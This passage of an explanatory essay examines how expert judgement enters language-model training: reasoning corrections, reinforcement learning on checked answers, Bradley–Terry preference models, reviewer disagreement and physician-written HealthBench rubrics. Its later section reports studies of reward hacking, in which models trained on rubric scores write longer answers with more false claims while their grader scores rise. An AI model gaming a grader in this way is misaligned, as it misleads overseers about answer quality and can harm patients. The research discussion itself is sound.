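The most direct way to fix the dosage notes is for the doctor to add the reason, as in "kidney function reduced, so 5 mg". The model could then learn what the dose depends on and detect when a new prompt lacks that fact. A developer can ask for reasons in any field where experts can give them. This takes more of the expert's time, and the surgeons' omissions show that experts may still leave things out when asked for a thorough account.

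In mathematics, companies pay people to correct a model's reasoning instead of writing their own. In the essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, who trains such models, describes a friend's work for Outlier, a data-labelling platform. The friend sets a question with a single final answer and supplies that answer, and the model tries to reason towards it. He marks the first wrong step and writes a correct one, and the model continues from there. Reaching a sound solution usually takes up to three or four corrections.

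This is one person's account, but it shows how the arrangement limits what an expert contributes. The transcript contains the model's approach, corrected where it failed, and the mathematician's own approach may have been quite different. He also earns nothing for a question the model solves quickly, which encourages him to concentrate on the model's weaknesses and discourages him from recording how he handles routine problems.

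A second person can draw out steps that an expert skips. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, propose pairing an expert with a questioner who knows enough to follow her but not enough to share her assumptions. The pair record a conversation about one of her decisions, and the questioner asks about any gap in her reasoning, sometimes by asking what she would have done if the circumstances had been different. Someone then edits the transcript into training examples. This resembles the work of MYCIN's knowledge engineers, except that the product is prose instead of rules.

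Zou and Xu tested the method on judgements about fiction, comparing 20 pieces of reasoning from dialogue with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three language models scored the pieces, which were not labelled by source. The dialogue pieces averaged 4.80 for how natural the reasoning looked, against 1.30 for the solo pieces, and every dialogue piece scored higher than every solo one. The dialogue pieces showed no statistically significant advantage in completeness or in the use of hypothetical alternatives, and the solo pieces packed in more information.

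The experiment supports only the narrow and unsurprising claim that language models find edited conversation more like live thinking than an essay. An advantage in completeness would have mattered more for recovering skipped steps, but that result was uncertain. The experiment also did not measure how well a model learns from the texts. The authors were the only pair studied, so the results cannot support their wider theory that participants need six traits and that choosing the right people matters more than refining the procedure. They say that an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 examples. If those examples prove useful in training, the method would be far cheaper than the surgeons' interviews.

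### Learning from results without demonstrations

Developers can avoid the gaps in experts' explanations by not using explanations. In reinforcement learning from checkable results, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach in early 2025 with R1-Zero, a forerunner of its model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek did not fine-tune R1-Zero on human-written reasoning, but the model still became much better at mathematics and programming.

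R1-Zero's underlying model had already learned from a vast amount of human text. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a small set of readable worked examples. R1-Zero's result still weakens the claim that a model needs experts' reasoning to learn to solve such problems. circe credits expert corrections with helping AI systems reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the essay does not compare them with training on checked answers alone.

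Learning from results also avoids the prize-or-frog mistake in principle, because the model learns from the effects of its actions and does not have to treat them as an informed person's choices. Yet it can't recover evidence that nobody supplies. Suppose a developer rewards the dosage model for matching the dose in each note. If it writes "10 mg" with probability q, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

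which is highest when q is 1. The model would stop giving 5 mg altogether and would overdose every patient with weak kidneys. Its score would rise from 58% to 70%.

If the model could request and receive the kidney results during training, it would match the dose every time after asking, so training would instead favour asking. But the developer would need to have the results, and she could then also have added them to the notes.

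The method works best where a program can easily check an answer and a failed attempt harms nobody, as in mathematics and much of programming. In medicine, an outcome may take months to appear and may depend on many things besides the prescription, and nobody can let a model experiment with doses on patients. For written medical advice, developers can reward answers that meet a physician's list of criteria, but the training then depends again on what an expert can state.

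A developer who checks only the final answer also learns little about the reasoning, because two mistakes can cancel out and produce a correct answer. This may not matter to a user who wants only the number, but a doctor deciding whether to trust a recommendation needs to know what it is based on.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Written reasons help a model only to the extent that they describe what the expert relied on, but experts may get this wrong. The people in Polanyi's shock experiments named the wrong syllables, and Sullivan and colleagues cite research in which experts made errors as well as omissions when describing their own work. Zou and Xu warn that an expert who feels challenged may defend her judgement with consistent, persuasive reasons that played no part in it. Their questioner might therefore elicit false reasons as well as true ones.

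The surgeon studies can't show how common this is. They compared what surgeons said while teaching with what surgeons said in interviews, so they measured omissions better than errors. If every surgeon mentioned a step that none of them relied on, the studies would have counted it as a success.

In mathematics the mismatch does little harm. A proof is valid if each step follows, whether or not anyone thought of it in that order, and the reasoning on Outlier is reconstructed from a known answer anyway. A doctor's stated reason can't be checked independently in this way. Suppose a doctor says she lowers the dose for older patients, but she is actually responding to their kidney results without noticing. Older people often have weaker kidneys, so her explanation fits most of her notes. A model that learns her explanation will give too low a dose to a healthy 80-year-old and too high a dose to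 a 40-year-old with kidney disease.

A developer could detect this by comparing what she says with what she does. Her doses would vary with kidney results among patients of the same age, but not with age among patients with the same kidney results. Goldberg's method of fitting a formula to an expert's judgements can separate the effects of age and kidney function if the kidney results were recorded and the data include enough young patients with weak kidneys and old patients with healthy ones.

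## Preference comparisons that reduce a verdict to one choice

An expert who cannot explain her judgement can still say which of two answers she prefers, and chatbot developers rely heavily on such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a labeller reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The labeller gives no reasons, so she cannot give false ones, but her choice records very little of what she thought.

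### From a choice to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B,

P(labeller picks A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. For each recorded choice, training reduces

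−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

This penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.05 if the chosen answer leads by 3, and rises to 3.05 if the rejected answer leads by 3. Adding 10 to every score would not change the penalty, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a physician compares two replies to a question about a painkiller and picks the first because it warns about another drug the patient takes. The first reply is also longer and uses bullet points. The record does not show whether she chose it for the warning, the length or the layout. It also omits how sure she was, and whether she thought the second reply was slightly worse or dangerous. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls ignoring the actual difference between answers a fundamental flaw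 in preference data, and reports that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text format.

The labeller may not have had a firm preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that recorded choices range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them, and that developers have no tools for telling these apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers did not use such choices to test models.

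### An answer that most reviewers like and some think dangerous

Suppose 60% of reviewers value answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.9. The other 40% also value B at 0.9, but they see a danger in A and value it at −5.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of reviewers | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Value to 40% of reviewers | −5 | 0.9 |
| Mean value | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |

If d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the average penalty is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d). This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model therefore scores A above B, and further training pushes the chatbot towards A, even though its mean value is 2.3 lower than B's.

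The developer has already used every vote here, as with a soft label. Training on the majority of five votes instead would only widen A's lead, to 0.77.

Now suppose the 40% had valued A at 0.8 instead of −5. They would still have picked B, so the votes would be identical, but A would be the better answer on average, with a mean value of 0.92. No training method can distinguish the two situations using only the votes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result for whole models. If one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another, the choices do not show which prompt matters more, so no algorithm that uses only choices can always select the model the developer would prefer.

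The mean is not always the right target either. If the 40% noticed a drug interaction that everyone else missed, as with an overlooked microaneurysm, the majority is mistaken about A. If they were too cautious, A may be fine.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the quality she was told to judge. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want information about grants for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant information that poorer students badly need.

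They proved that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers. The reason lies in the point where the penalty is smallest. Apart from a small term that keeps the scores finite, every answer a must there satisfy

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b),

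where the sums run over the other answers and p(a, b) is the share of labellers who pick a over b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for the answer, and the right side is the number it actually won. An answer with more wins therefore needs a higher score. The proof assumes that labellers compare every pair equally often.

With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose the developer adds a poor answer, C, which every reviewer values at 0.

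| | Votes won against A | Votes won against B | Votes won against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The ranking depends partly on which other answers the developer included. It also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A falsely said that C was better than B, B's count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would rank first again.

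Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a condition under which the ranking by score matches the ranking by mean value. Roughly, hidden context must add the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every answer. The example breaks this condition because reviewers agree exactly about B and differ by six points about A. In general, even unlimited comparisons cannot recover the mean.

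Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible values instead of one score. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and the probability that a labeller picks a over b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the three-answer example, A wins 60% of votes against both B and C, although B always beats C. No set of single scores can produce this pattern, but a wide spread for A comes close, and it alerts the developer to the disagreement. It does not reveal how bad the danger is. To match A's 60% share against B, the model must still give A the higher mean, so the developer has to use the spread as a warning.

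Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which labellers had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied to each pair. They measured how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious versions of the model scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range.

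| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a list of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
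| Probabilities for a list of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range reduced the harmful preferences only when the team also scored answers cautiously. But the method did detect the mixture. The mean-and-spread model attributed 89% of the variation in value to the answers for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. The team scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot on the results.

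### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers to everyday chatbot requests. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found disagreement about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

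| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request had more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
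| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors contributed to only a minority of disputes, whereas many disagreements over the retinal photographs came from missed lesions. But the researchers inferred the causes of the disputes from the text, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that HelpSteer2's creators excluded unsafe content, which probably explains why the dataset shows no disputes over safety.

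Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted score gaps on these disputed pairs much like those on pairs where people agreed. When the team used the size of the gap to identify disputed pairs, the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even for models trained on every vote. This is partly because a small gap can mean either that everyone finds the answers equally good or that people are sharply divided.

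A version of the mean-and-spread model that also used ties and strength of preference scored 0.615 at identifying disputes on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, it predicted people's choices about as accurately as the standard model (66.4% against 66.3%). The original training method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.549 and 0.573 at identifying disputes, but predicted only 53.3% of MultiPref choices correctly.

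Developers also use language models as judges to compare chatbots. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on, about as often as in pairs they agreed on (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57.3% of disputed pairs and 64.6% of pairs people agreed on. When one answer in a disputed pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

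The judge also scored replies to ambiguous requests, giving an average of 8.48 out of 10 to those that covered several meanings and 6.94 to those that asked what the user meant. This preference could do harm in a case like the dosage notes, where the best reply was to ask for the patient's kidney results.

### Deleting the dissent

Many developers remove disagreement before training. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports discarding 15% of its samples because labellers could not agree on the better output. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each HelpSteer2 pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, the midpoint of the scale. Agreement rose from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.878 only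 because conflicting judgements had been removed.

This procedure would keep the pair of answers A and B. Of five reviewers, three would call A slightly better (+1) and two would call B much better (−3). The three most similar judgements are the +1s, so the procedure would discard the two −3s as outliers and the final label would be "A slightly better". But the average of all five judgements is −0.6, which favours B.

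### When the judges are experts

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. They first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies (an intraclass correlation of 0.269). For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

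The lowest figure was for how well a reply made clear the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, explaining in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought a reply only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2. Averaging those grades gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

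In Jafari and colleagues' study, raters disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points. Replies about suicide and self-harm, which the paper describes as the most disputed, were marginally lower at 0.598, and replies about attention-deficit disorder were lowest at 0.461. Because the study had three raters, it can show that experts may disagree this much, but not how often they do.

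Comparisons might have removed some of this disagreement. The intraclass correlation used here counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict psychiatrist and a lenient one can still agree on which of two replies is better. But the psychiatrists also seemed to relate the qualities differently. One psychiatrist's ratings for empathy and for stating limits rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), while another's were almost unrelated (0.05). These two might therefore choose differently between a warm reply without a disclaimer and a cold reply with one. The team did not collect comparisons, so this is untested.

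### Recording more than the choice

A developer could also ask for the strength of a preference, the reasons for it or a separate score for each quality. Wang and colleagues tested all three on the same prompts and answers. They used a numerical strength m of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and tried two ways of adding it to the penalty:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

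−m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The first requires a wider gap when the preference is stronger, and the second gives strong preferences more weight. The team measured how often each model picked the right answer on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Choices alone | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a wider gap | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
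| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of five separate qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Choices alone, in a model that writes its verdict | 90.0 |
| Choices with written reasons, in a model that writes its verdict | 88.1 |

Including strength of preference added 1.2 points or nothing, depending on the formula. Separate scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity did no better than helpfulness alone, and written reasons made the model worse. When the team trained a chatbot directly on the preferences, weighting them by strength barely changed its score on the Arena Hard benchmark (52.9 against 52.8). These results come from fewer than 7,000 pairs of general requests and free-form reasons. Wang and colleagues note that more structured explanations or another field could give different results.

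RewardBench is also a poor place to look for the benefit of recording strength. Within most of its categories every pair counts equally, so a model earns as much for spotting a small improvement in style as for avoiding a dangerous answer. Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure that difference. They asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. If w is the amount a labeller would pay to move from B to A, training reduces

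(r_A − r_B − w)².

In the A and B example, 60% of reviewers value A 0.1 more than B, and 40% value it 5.9 less. The penalty is smallest at the average of these differences, 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 5.9 = −2.3, which is also the difference between the mean values of A and B.

Labellers said that naming an amount took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing. In 401 small tests with models that differed on only three prompts, the method that used these amounts favoured the model the labeller liked better 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a method that used only choices. Results from full training were more mixed.

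| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| New pairs, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts made the model better at predicting choices that labellers cared about and worse at predicting choices about style, without raising its overall accuracy. However, the labellers never had to pay these amounts, and anyone who exaggerates can greatly shift an average. If 99% of reviewers valued A at 1.0 and the remaining 1% claimed a value of −50, A's mean would be 0.49 and B would win.

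A labeller's behaviour may show how strongly they prefer an answer without anyone asking them. People often choose faster when their preference is strong, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each person's choices by speed and trains the model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the choice was faster. In simulations with artificial response times, this method needed 61 to 83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry. Real response times also depend on the length of the text and the labeller's habits.

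### The case for comparisons

People can compare things more consistently than they rate them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 for composition, colour and three other qualities, and compared pairs of the same paintings. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comparisons did better in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

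The comparisons required 45,900 judgements, far more than the 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

Comparisons can also capture a judgement that the expert can't put into words. A teacher may see that one explanation will confuse a pupil and another won't, without being able to say why. She can still choose between them, and a model may find the pattern if she makes enough choices. This is close to Polanyi's account of teaching by pointing at instances. Wang and colleagues found some support for this idea. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one. The researchers also suspect that their model did better without written reasons because it could work out for itself what made one answer better, and did so more effectively than people had explained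 it.

Many comparisons can recover a scale. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts each answer one point above the next. It then predicts that people will pick A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. This works if all labellers share one scale, their random errors follow the formula for every pair, and enough comparisons link the answers. If each pair has only a few votes, the model also has to pool similar pairs, as Raghu's network did with photographs.

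The resulting scale measures how reliably people prefer one answer to another, which may not match how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula would give both pairs a similar gap in scores.

The scale also has no fixed zero. If every answer to a prompt is dangerous, comparisons will still put one of them first. To deal with the same limitation, Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and let the comparisons determine the order. Two ways of turning the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by an average of 0.157 points with these fixed points and 0.282 without them.

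For medical answers, a developer could similarly ask physicians to compare replies for clarity or tact and separately to mark any that are unsafe. The 40% who objected to answer A could then record the danger, and with a written list of criteria they could also specify what it was.

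## Physicians' rubrics for grading medical answers

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025 with the help of 262 physicians. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language model generated most of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations from material the physicians had listed. Physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Zheng, Li and colleagues count 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation, in *ClinConsensus* (2026).

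### How HealthBench scores an answer

Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. Positive weights reward something the answer should do, and negative weights penalise something it should avoid. A grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

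Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain, and two replies meet different criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | 10 | met | not met |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it | 7 | met | met |
| Suggests another painkiller, such as paracetamol | 5 | not met | met |
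| Lists signs of internal bleeding | 4 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 4 | not met | met |
| Says the usual dose is safe for this patient | −10 | not met | not met |
| Score | | 17/30 = 0.57 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

The second reply scores higher even though it doesn't mention the interaction. If it had also called the usual dose safe, it would have scored only 10/30, or 0.33. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums, in which easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. An alternative is to group criteria so that an answer earns their points only by meeting all of them. If the first two criteria formed one item worth 17, the first reply would still score 0.57, but the second would drop to 13/30, or 0.43.

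HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to grade answers. OpenAI compared the model's judgements with physicians' on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The model's agreement with physicians was 0.709 on macro F1, a measure where 1 is perfect, while physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic. The model was therefore about as reliable as another physician on these shared criteria. The comparison did not cover the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation.

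Professionals are now paid to write and check grading criteria. Outlier, the platform that pays circe's friend to correct a model's mathematics, belongs to Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback becomes rubrics. At Alibaba in China, Zheng's team worked with 141 physicians to build 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each.

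### Where physicians disagree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts from OpenAI's comparison. The verdicts came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged on one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The researchers fitted the model

verdict = average + physician + criterion + residual,

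where the verdict is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". The physician term shows how lenient each physician is overall, and the criterion term shows how often answers meet each criterion. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, criteria for 15.8% and the residual for 81.8%. In a separate analysis of which cases physicians disagreed on, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

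Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the residual to case-specific disagreement and conclude that the limit it sets on graders' agreement is largely structural. But the model has no term for the case, so the residual also contains real differences between answers. If two physicians both pass one answer and both fail another on the same criterion, they agree on both answers, but the difference between the answers still goes into the residual.

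The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who grade the same case disagree about 22% of the time. If verdicts are coded as 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61% of it lies between graders of the same case and 39% between cases. Criteria explain 15.8 of those 39 percentage points. At least 23 of the 81.8 residual points therefore reflect differences between cases on which physicians agreed.

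The small physician term means that few physicians are much stricter than others overall. Removing the verdicts of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. However, a physician can be strict about emergency referrals and lenient about tone, which a term for overall leniency doesn't capture. Adding a term for each combination of physician and criterion halved the criterion's share of the variance, which suggests that such differences account for roughly 8% of the total. Jafari's psychiatrists had a similar dispute over what counts as stating an AI system's limits.

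No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate disagreements caused by differing standards from those caused by lapses. Also, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so many cases that would divide a larger panel show no disagreement, as with the retinal photographs that had only a few grades each.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 cases, the researchers could also use labels that physicians had separately given to the conversations.

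| What the conversation contained | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute, relative to no uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

These labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, but this figure understates how much of the disagreement better-written conversations could remove. If the cases with missing context had been disputed as rarely as the others, the subset would have had about 500 fewer disputes out of 1,640, a reduction of almost a third. Borgohain and Mariathas take the 3.4% as a sign that better-written conversations would remove little of the disagreement, but when each case is recorded only as disputed or not, even a cause that doubles the risk of a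 dispute explains little of the variance.

Missing context may not have caused all of those extra disputes. The comparison does not appear to hold the criterion constant, and physicians disagreed most (30.0%) on the group of criteria about whether an answer sought context. Those criteria may be harder to apply.

The result for real medical uncertainty also shows less than it seems to. The interval allows for odds up to 25% higher, and the physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, not how to treat the patient. Two physicians who would prescribe different drugs can still agree that an answer described the evidence as mixed.

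The data therefore suggest that a developer will gain little by replacing strict or lenient graders, and should try supplying the facts that a conversation lacks. The data do not show that most of the remaining disagreement is unavoidable.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning for questions whose answers a program can't check. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, a rubric lists what earns points.

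Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, scored them using the rubric. The team either added up the weights or showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall. On HealthBench, training on it led to scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's rating without a rubric.

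In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model was trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

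Physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from reference answers. Experts are still needed, because a good reference answer contains expert knowledge. Without reference answers, the model-written rubrics did almost four points worse.

The weights mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria did not change it. Dawes similarly found that formulas with equal weights predicted better than those copied from experts. But the team suspects that its negative criteria were poor, since writing good ones requires anticipating a model's worst mistakes.

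The HealthBench gains are hard to interpret because both training and testing used rubrics and GPT-4o-mini. The model could have improved partly by learning what rubrics tend to reward. Its gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was smaller, at up to 7%, but is better evidence of general improvement.

### Higher scores without better answers

A model can raise its rubric score without improving its answers, either because the grader wrongly gives credit or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately. They trained two copies of a small model on 12,519 medical questions, one with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the other with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers using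 the same rubrics.

At regular intervals during training, the team took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured how much of that credit all three outside judges rejected. The rejected share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, although its training score kept rising.

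The graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer implied but didn't state, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. For example, a grader might accept "ibuprofen can interact with other medicines" as the warning about warfarin.

A better grader did not solve the second problem. The outside judges preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

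| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely cause in the rubrics, which a model had written. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether the answer was correct or left something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put less weight on inclusion, but the share is still 76%. A physician can easily list what an answer should mention, but not every way it could mislead a patient.

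This is strong evidence that the rubric and overall judgement can diverge, but the overall judgements came from language models. The team found that these models agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as people agree with each other, but this does not show that physicians would make the same overall judgements. The team trained each version only once and did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

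*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric criteria at each training step so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

### Physicians' own answers

HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran eight models on it and dropped it from a new medical index because the models' scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less.

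OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. According to *MDIA* (2026), it has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, on work such as advising on patients, writing documents and medical research. Its scoring deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which makes it harder to gain points by writing more.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the first scores. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran the models itself, a conflict of interest that *MDIA* warns about.

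*InclusionMed* reports later, independent results, which are higher. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61 in each of five kinds of clinical work, so its overall score must be at least 61. For the same reason, Claude Opus 5.5's overall score must be at least 58. Seven of the ten leading models did worst on criteria about gathering or clarifying information, the skill required in the earlier dosage example, where the kidney results were missing.

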